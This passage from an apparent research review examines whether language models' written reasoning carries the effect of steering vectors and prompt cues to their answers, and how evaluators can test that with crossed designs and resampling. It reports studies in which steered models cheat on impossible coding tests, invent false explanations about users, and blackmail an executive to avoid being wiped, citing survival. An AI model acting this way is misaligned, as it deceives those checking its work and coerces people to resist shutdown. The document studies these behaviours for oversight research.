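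The results also may not extend to reasoning models. With gpt-oss-20b, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was again above 0.9. Steering barely changed this model's answers, even on anachronisms, where the direction predicted them well. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models settle their answers mostly within the chain of thought. They tested only one such model, and a different way of steering might have worked better.

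### Composed and emotional text in a steered Claude

Anthropic's emotion study steered a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with vectors built from the model's own stories. Claude wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics and was told never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, so that the vector would reflect less content unrelated to emotion.

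Steering strength is the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the model's activations at the layer where it is added. At a strength of 0.05, the vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation.

One experiment resembles the gamble evaluation, except that the model wrote no reasoning. Claude chose between pairs of activities, such as writing poetry and data entry, and the researchers measured its preference by comparing the probabilities of the answers A and B. They then steered the model's activations on the tokens describing half of the 64 activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess, by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77% of the time. Steering can therefore change a preference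 even when the model writes no reasoning that might show the cause.

The researchers measured reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task it checks, on seven impossible programming tasks. These are the approximate rates of cheating at the two ends of the range:

| Vector | Steering away from it (−0.1) | Steering towards it (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

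In one task, Claude had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated in 30% of runs without steering, and in every run when steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05. Steering in the opposite direction at the same strength eliminated the cheating.

The transcripts that Anthropic published from this task differ sharply in tone. When "calm" was reduced, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was increased, it noticed that most of the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums. It wrote code that checked ten elements of a list and then applied the formula, which gives a wrong total if the spacing changes later in the list. The researchers saw no clear signs of emotion in the second transcript.

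This observation is one of the study's best-known results, but the paper doesn't report how often it occurred. The full paper describes it only in the single "desperate" transcript, while Anthropic's summary refers to "some cases". The section on reward hacking reports how often the model cheated, but not how often its text looked emotional. Cheating without visible emotion may therefore have been typical under the "desperate" vector or fairly rare.

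The published comparison sets the composed transcript beside an unsteered run in which Claude didn't cheat. Claude cheats in 30% of unsteered runs, so it would be more useful to compare steered cheating with unsteered cheating. If readers who didn't know which transcripts were steered couldn't tell them apart, the text would contain no visible trace of the vector. If they could, the trace might be subtler than capital letters, such as how soon the model gives up on an honest solution.

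The composed transcript meets one of the three standards because the model's premises for its shortcut are true. Most of the test lists were evenly spaced. The transcript also shows the cheating, which is all a monitor for bad code would need, but it doesn't show why the model accepted a shortcut it might otherwise have rejected.

The same vector had a much more visible effect in another test. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be wiped and had evidence that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering and in 72% when steered towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. The reasoning in the steered runs became increasingly frantic. In one transcript, the assistant lists blackmail as highly unethical and then calls the threat "my only chance to survive", which comes close to naming the consideration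 that gained weight.

The "desperate" vector doesn't always produce a composed tone. The tone may depend on whether the situation gives the model something to be desperate about. An imminent shutdown is easier to write about desperately than a slow function for adding numbers. The evaluator in the gamble study therefore can't assume that a vector that leaves traces in one kind of scenario will leave them in another.

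Some vectors change the text mainly by removing content. Steering away from "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Unsteered transcripts usually contain some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when the model goes through with it. Reading one steered transcript wouldn't reveal this effect, because the effect is missing text.

### Made-up explanations for a changed request

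A steered model can invent facts about its own conversation as well as about the outside world. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the activations of six open-weight reasoning models (7 to 32 billion parameters) so that they acted on a request other than the one in the prompt. For example, when a user asked for a haiku about a cellphone, the model reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about quarks. When Ou had the models quote the request back, they gave the substituted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

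Ou then added warnings to the prompt. Under every type of warning, the four models whose haikus could be scored reliably wrote about the real topic alone in 3% to 4% of replies. In R1-Qwen-7B, the reasoning often explained the conflict with a story about the user, who had supposedly changed their mind or made a mistake:

| Warning in the prompt | Reasoning with an invented story about the user |
|---|---|
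| Something is off | 8% |
| Reread the request | 33% |
| The real topic, by name | 46% |

The model explained away the evidence against the substituted topic more often when that evidence was clearer. In the other 71% of warned replies, it kept to the substituted topic without giving a story. The percentages for stories come from one model. Each success rate is based on 96 haikus, but these are closer to 32 independent results because repeated replies to the same combination were almost always alike.

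Ou interprets this as the model forming a different belief about the request and then defending it. A simpler reading is that the model misperceives its input and accurately reports what it perceives. Ou replies that the models also overrode a readable warning that the intervention had not altered. On either reading, the reasoning contains false statements about the user that sound like a helpful assistant trying to be charitable.

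Ordinary steering did not reproduce the effect. At low strengths the text stayed on the real topic, and at strengths high enough to change the topic, it usually broke down into repetition. A risk-taking vector might therefore never make a model misreport its prompt, but the evaluator can still look for milder errors, such as invented premises that support the gamble. For example, a steered model's reasoning might include "the user seems comfortable with risk" when the scenario contains nothing about the user's attitude. The evaluator can check such statements against the prompt, even though the choice itself has no correct answer.

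### Detecting an injected concept

Ou's models gave no sign of noticing that their activations had been changed, but other models sometimes do. Ou describes 2025 work in which Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, added concepts to models' activations. The models could sometimes report that a concept had been added and name it, and frontier models did this best.

Ou suggests that the results differ because the researchers changed different things. A concept unrelated to the request can stand out against it, but if the model's representation of the request itself has changed, the model has no unaltered version to compare it with. This is plausible, but the models also differed, and Ou leaves open whether a frontier model would notice a changed request.

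A risk-taking vector falls somewhere between these cases. It doesn't replace the request, but risk is already relevant to a gamble, so extra attention to it may not seem out of place. The same vector might be easier to notice while the model is translating a recipe.

Reports of detection mean little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a model reports an injected thought in 30 of 100 steered runs and 10 of 100 unsteered ones. If half of all runs are steered, 75% of its reports are correct. If only one run in 20 is steered, the share drops to

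(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

The vector can also produce a correct report when the model hasn't detected it. A vector like the one in the Messi example pushes the model towards yes, so it would also favour a yes to "Do you notice an injected thought?" A vector for gambling makes words about gambling more likely, so a model that has to guess the concept may well name it. The evaluator therefore needs unsteered runs, runs with random vectors, and unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. If steering also makes the model say yes to "Can fish drive cars?", its report of an injected thought is not evidence of detection.

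Even reliable detection would meet only the first standard in the list, which is noticing the interference. A model might correctly report a thought about gambling and still choose A for the same reasons as before, or it might choose B without being able to say whether the thought made a difference. A vector can also be strong enough to change a close decision but too weak for the model to notice, so if the model reports nothing, the evaluator can't conclude that the vector had no effect.

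### Turning transcripts into testable hypotheses

Steered transcripts can suggest which considerations changed. In the blackmail test, pushing Anthropic's model towards "angry" raised the rate of blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which it fell. In the transcripts at 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage, so the rate may have fallen because disclosure replaced blackmail rather than because the model behaved better. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether public disclosures become more common at the strengths where blackmail declines.

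For the gamble, the evaluator might notice that steered reasoning seldom mentions the chance of getting nothing. She should first check whether this holds beyond the transcripts where she noticed it. Suppose raters who don't know which replies are steered find that chance mentioned in 90% of unsteered replies, 88% of replies with a random vector and 55% of replies with the risk-taking vector. Then the risk-taking vector probably makes the model write less about bad outcomes.

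When steering switches a model's choice from A to B and its reasoning mentions getting nothing less often, the drop in mentions doesn't establish why it chose B. The model may already favour B and leave out the drawbacks. To test this, the evaluator can look separately at scenarios where the model picks A both with and without steering. If mentions of getting nothing also become rarer there, the model can't be omitting them to justify a switch, because it didn't switch.

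She can then change the scenarios and see whether the choices respond as each explanation predicts:

| Possible effect of the vector | Test | Expected result with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes count for less | Replace "nothing" with a loss of $20 | The gambling rate falls less than it does without steering |
| The model overestimates its chances | Omit the probability and ask for an estimate from a description of the game | The estimates are higher than without steering |
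| The model favours the word "gamble" | Describe the same payoffs without that word | The effect of steering shrinks or disappears |

The $20 loss lowers the gamble's average payoff to 0.5 × $120 − 0.5 × $20 = $50, equal to the certain payment. Suppose this reduces the gambling rate from 40% to 20% without steering, but only from 55% to 50% with it. The steered model is then less sensitive to the loss, as the transcripts suggested. If the rate fell by 20 points both with and without steering, the evaluator would have little reason to think that the vector had changed how much weight the model gives to bad outcomes, even if the steered reasoning rarely mentioned them.

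## Whether the written reasoning carries the intervention's effect to the answer

Suppose the evaluator has found that her risk-taking vector makes the model write less about the chance of getting nothing. That change in the text may make the model gamble more, or the vector may act directly on the final line. To tell these explanations apart, she can swap the reasoning between the two conditions, as she did with the professor's remark.

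### Crossing the text with the intervention

For each scenario, she saves one text that the model wrote with steering and one that it wrote without. The model then reads each text from the beginning and writes only the final line, once with steering on and once with it off. This time every answer is readable, and the model picks B, the gamble, at these rates:

| | Text written without steering | Text written with steering |
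|---|---|---|
| Steering off when answering | 25% | 40% |
| Steering on when answering | 30% | 50% |

Let P(i, j) be the rate in a cell, where i is 1 if steering is on while the model reads and answers, and j is 1 if it was on while the model wrote the text. Each rate is the average over all scenarios of

Σ p_j(r | x) · p_i(B | x, r)

summed over every reasoning text r. This is the earlier formula for an answer after reasoning, except that the text and the answer can now come from different conditions. Four effects follow from the table:

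- Total effect: P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = 50% − 25% = 25 points
- Natural direct effect: P(1, 0) − P(0, 0) = 30% − 25% = 5 points
- Natural indirect effect: P(0, 1) − P(0, 0) = 40% − 25% = 15 points
- Combination: P(1, 1) − P(1, 0) − P(0, 1) + P(0, 0) = 50% − 30% − 40% + 25% = 5 points

Steering adds 5 points if the model keeps its original text, and the steered text adds 15 points with steering off. Together they add 25 points, 5 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because some decisions are close enough that both together can change them but neither can alone. The steered text alone therefore produces 60% of the full effect (15/25), while removing it would eliminate 80% (20/25). A paper that reports a "share mediated" should state which of these it means.

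The effects are called natural because each scenario keeps the text that the model would have written for it in that condition. Medical researchers can't give a patient a drug while keeping her blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug, so they need strong assumptions to estimate these effects. With a language model, the evaluator can paste in the text from the other condition.

She still needs a lot of replies. With 200 per cell, treated as independent, the combination has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so an estimate of 5 points could easily be noise. Twenty replies per scenario would reduce the error to about 1.5 points.

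The same design works for fine-tuning if the original and fine-tuned models are each given the other's reasoning. When the intervention is the professor's remark, texts that quote him are again a problem.

### Cued reasoning under a prompt without the cue

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using only reasoning that didn't mention the cue. They added a remark to MMLU questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each question 100 times with the remark and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the remark raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked by hand one sample of the model's reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

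They then removed the remark from the question, added the first sentence of that text below it, and had the model finish the reasoning and answer, repeating this 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

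Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Reasoning involves repeated choices about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back and check. The remark can bias each choice slightly towards one answer without producing a sentence that looks wrong. In their full set of texts, the word "Wait", which often precedes rechecking, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the remark.

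Small shifts in the written reasoning can add up to a large effect on the decision. A model might write ten sentences about the gamble, each for or against it, and gamble if at least six are in favour. If each sentence has an even chance of being favourable, the model gambles in 38% of runs. If the professor's remark raises that chance to 60%, it gambles in 63%. The reasoning would contain, on average, only one more favourable sentence than before, which could be true, so the text could carry the whole effect of the remark without any sign of the professor.

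The experiment doesn't measure how much of the remark's average effect passes through the written reasoning, however, because every text was chosen because it ended in the suggested answer. A model sometimes reaches the same wrong answer without the remark, and transferring that reasoning would probably also raise the rate of that answer as the text neared its conclusion. Estimating the natural indirect effect requires a random sample of cued texts, including those in which the model didn't give the professor's suggested answer. In the gamble example, an evaluator who transferred only the steered texts that led to B might well find a rate near 100% instead of the 40% in the table.

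Macar and colleagues came closer to an average in a study of hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a gender and ethnicity. Models' reasoning almost never mentions such biases. The researchers grouped the sentences in the reasoning by meaning, then estimated how much of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names was explained by which kinds of sentence appeared. The share averaged 77.5% across eight résumés, and the result was statistically significant for five.

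That figure may be too high because it comes from a regression, not from moving text between prompts. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts rejection almost perfectly, but the researchers point out that it has hardly any effect because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. If the regression includes such sentences, it will count them as carrying the bias.

### Resampling instead of editing by hand

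An evaluator could test one sentence of the reasoning by deleting it or writing a replacement. Macar and colleagues argue instead for resampling, in which the model writes many continuations from the same point and the evaluator selects one with the content she wants. A handwritten sentence may be one the model would never produce at that point, and the model may ignore or correct it for that reason.

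They compared the approaches in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context barely changed the outcome. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

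Resampled and handwritten sentences differed less in their immediate effects. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones shifted the model's plan in the text just after them. Besides being more natural, the resampled sentences may have been more specific to the situation and therefore more persuasive. Even so, a null result from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

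Resampling can also account for ideas that reappear after being deleted. If the evaluator deletes "the gamble pays nothing half the time", the model may make the same point two sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, then measured the change in outcome.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often each kind of response occurred. When the steered Claude called blackmail "my only chance to survive", that sentence may therefore have done little to cause the blackmail. The survival motive could still have had an effect without being stated, and Macar and colleagues tested four other models, not Claude.

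Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the outcome. But a sentence that proposes telling an executive his affair will be exposed already states most of the decision to blackmail him, so its effect doesn't explain why the model made that plan.

### Steering only the thinking

The published experiment closest to the steered gamble is in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which offered models either a guaranteed payment of $10 to $100 or a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With thinking on and no steering, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the payment to the gamble once the gamble's average was higher. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Steering it with a fear vector made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on the payoffs.

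In the main experiments, Tak and colleagues applied the vector during both the thinking and the answer. In an additional comparison, they applied it only during the thinking. This didn't reliably reduce the change in behaviour, and on several tasks the two versions gave broadly similar results. They think this suggests that much of the vector's influence passes through the reasoning.

That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text. As a model writes, it stores internal activations for every token and uses them to compute later tokens. If the evaluator switches the steering vector off after the thinking, the stored activations still contain its effect. They could then influence the final answer even if the words themselves were neutral.

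To measure the effect of the text alone, she has to discard the stored results and have the unsteered model read the text from scratch, as in the 40% cell of the table. If the model gambled 48% of the time with the stored results and 40% without them, 8 percentage points of the effect would have come through the stored results rather than the text.

The comparison also covers only one model at one strength, which is at the top of the range the researchers recommend for it. An answer that repeats one of the options is much shorter than the thinking, so switching the vector off there removes only a small part of the steering. If the vector's effect was already near its maximum, that reduction would make little difference.

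Other results in the paper fit the idea that thinking amplifies a vector's effect. In some models, an anger vector led to harsher judgments of blame with thinking on, but had a weaker, absent or reversed effect with thinking off. Anthropic's experiment with pairs of activities showed, though, that a vector can have an effect without thinking.

### Evidence that answers bypass the reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, conclude that answers are often causally independent of the reasoning, which they call causal bypass. They worked on activations instead of text. At the tokens of the reasoning, they overwrote the model's activations with those from a matching run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They compared this drop, D_r, with the drop D_c from overwriting equally many tokens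 elsewhere in the prompt:

CMI = max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c)

On eight test items, CoT-mediated influence (CMI) was 0 for both factual questions, one of three arithmetic problems and one of three logic problems. The highest value was 0.564, on a logic problem.

The score can be 0 even when the answer depends on the reasoning. If overwriting the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 2 and overwriting other tokens lowers it by 3, the score is 0, although overwriting the reasoning alone made the answer about seven times less likely. The other tokens can include parts of the question, which nearly any answer depends on.

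The main test also used a model with only half a billion parameters, and it would hardly ever give the reference answers in that form. Their probabilities ranged from about one in 200,000 to one in 60 billion. Eight such items can't support a general claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer.

A larger test from September 2026 found the opposite for one of its two models. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models chains of made-up facts, each two to six links long. For example, a prompt might state that the owner of Blick is Tarn and the neighbour of Tarn is Voss, then ask for the neighbour of Blick's owner. The model had to write down each link.

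The researchers replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step had a different result, say Melp instead of Tarn. The prompt also gave Melp's neighbour, so they knew in advance what the answer should become if the model used the step. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, since damage to the model can change an answer too. They also tried editing the word in the text:

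| Answer changed to the predicted one | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced at the written step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Word edited in the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |

In the larger model, replacing activations at the written steps had the predicted result 75% to 79% of the time at every chain length, compared with only 11.3% at random positions. In the smaller model, the rate for written steps fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six. The written steps therefore lost much of their influence as the task got harder only in the smaller model.

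Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how far a model relies on its reasoning. But replacing activations at a single layer may understate that reliance, because the original word stays in the text and information about it can still reach later tokens through the layers below. Editing the text tests more directly whether the text carries an effect, and both models usually followed the edited text. Neither result extends easily to preferences, because a model can choose a gamble without writing anything, whereas it can answer a lookup only by following the links.

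Even when a model's reasoning as a whole affects its answer, many of the individual steps can have little effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the numbers in each step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with those steps altered too, to test whether it could support the answer alone. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. On MATH problems, over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less.

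These low scores partly reflect real redundancy. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy after the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps. But small numerical changes can also miss a step that the model uses. In the gamble, changing "averages $60" to "averages $61" would still leave the average above $50, so the step would score close to zero even if the choice depended on it entirely.

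### Edits that the model does not follow

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model writes its reasoning as a checklist or other fixed structure that fully determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false. Each statement is worth a set number of points, so changing a mark changes the correct total by a known amount. The researchers edited the structures that models had written and checked whether the final answers changed to match.

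Across 12 models, answers often agreed with the model's own structure but not with the edited one. This happened in an average of about 18% to 24% of cases on three of the four tasks and 7% on the fourth. The worst result was for Qwen3-235B on a task that required tracing a short program line by line and stating its output. Its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases but matched both that trace and the edited one in only 16%, a gap of 58 points.

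A model can fail to update its answer because it ignores the edited structure or because it can't work out what the structure implies. To reduce the second problem, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that computed the answer, so the models only had to pass it the structure. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases, and the researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the computation.

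But the tool would have reduced the gap under either explanation. Once a program computes the answer from whatever the model copies into it, the model has little opportunity to substitute its own answer. The program-tracing results suggest that some models did so. Larger Qwen models had larger gaps in program tracing, probably because they could read code well enough to get the output directly from the program.

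Strong instructions were much less reliable than the tool. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised the share of fully consistent cases from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to follow edited structures raised the chemistry figure to 73% but left the fact-checking figure almost unchanged.

Ignoring an edit can also be sensible. If the evaluator changes "the gamble averages $60" to "the gamble averages $30", a model that rechecks the prompt, which gives a 50% chance of $120, may correct the figure. It would then choose B despite the edit, even if its original calculation had determined its choice. Somov and colleagues' edits often contradicted the input in this way, so their results are better evidence about whether people can control a model by changing its reasoning than about whether the model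 used that reasoning before the edit.

An evaluator could use the tool approach for gambles by having the model write a value for each option and a program pick the option with the higher value. The written values would then determine the recorded choice. But the evaluator would be measuring how the model assigns values, and the model could no longer choose the certain payment for some other reason.

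### When the model has to write its reasoning

These results are easier to reconcile if the text's influence depends on how much the model needs it. Macar and colleagues draw on an argument by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) that some computations are too long for a model to complete in a single pass. The model has to write down intermediate conclusions to finish them, so those conclusions tend to appear in the text.

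The limit exists because a pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers before it, including those stored for earlier tokens. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token. That token enters the first layer on the next pass, so the calculation can continue.

The point at which written reasoning becomes necessary depends on the model, as Duzan and Stickland found with their chains of statements. As models improve, they will probably do more tasks without written steps, so a finding that the steps are necessary may not hold for the next version.

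A model can also use reasoning it doesn't need, as Cox and colleagues' misleading edits showed. An evaluator who only deletes the text will therefore underestimate its influence. The crossed design avoids this by comparing two complete texts.

A current model can probably multiply $120 by one half and compare the result with $50 without writing anything down. The evaluator could make written reasoning necessary by using a gamble with many stages, each with its own odds. The model would then have to write out the calculation, but it could still weigh the risk in a single pass without writing about it. A professor's remark or a steering vector could therefore affect the decision without changing the written arithmetic.

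### Natural text, stated conclusions and stated reasons

Even complete reasoning texts can seem out of place when the evaluator moves them between steered and unsteered runs. An unsteered model given frantic reasoning from a steered run may treat it as a mistake and start again, which would make the indirect effect look too small. The evaluator can check the probability the receiving model assigns to each text, and whether the estimates change when she leaves out the least probable ones. Letting the model continue from a partial text, as in *Thought Branches*, also allows it to reject the reasoning, whereas forcing the final line does not.

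Where she cuts the text can matter even more. If the steered reasoning ends with "so I'll take the gamble", nearly any model will write B next, and the text will seem to carry the entire effect. She should cut before the first sentence that states a choice, use the same rule in all four cells, and report results for several earlier cuts. If the effect appears only when the last sentence is included, that suggests the text recorded a decision without helping to produce it.

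This precaution doesn't fully solve the problem. A model may decide on B before it writes anything, then write four sentences that favour B without stating the choice. An unsteered model given those sentences may well pick B too. The text would then carry the effect to the final line as the formulas define it, even though the original model had decided before writing the text.

A sentence can also affect the answer for a reason other than the one it gives. In the gamble, the moved text might say that an extra $10 on average justifies the risk, but the model might pick B because of the text's confident tone. The evaluator can test this by lowering the prize to $100, so that the gamble averages $50, and changing the figures in the text to match but keeping the tone the same. If the model still picks B just as often, its choice didn't depend on the extra $10, even though the text containing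 that reason caused it.
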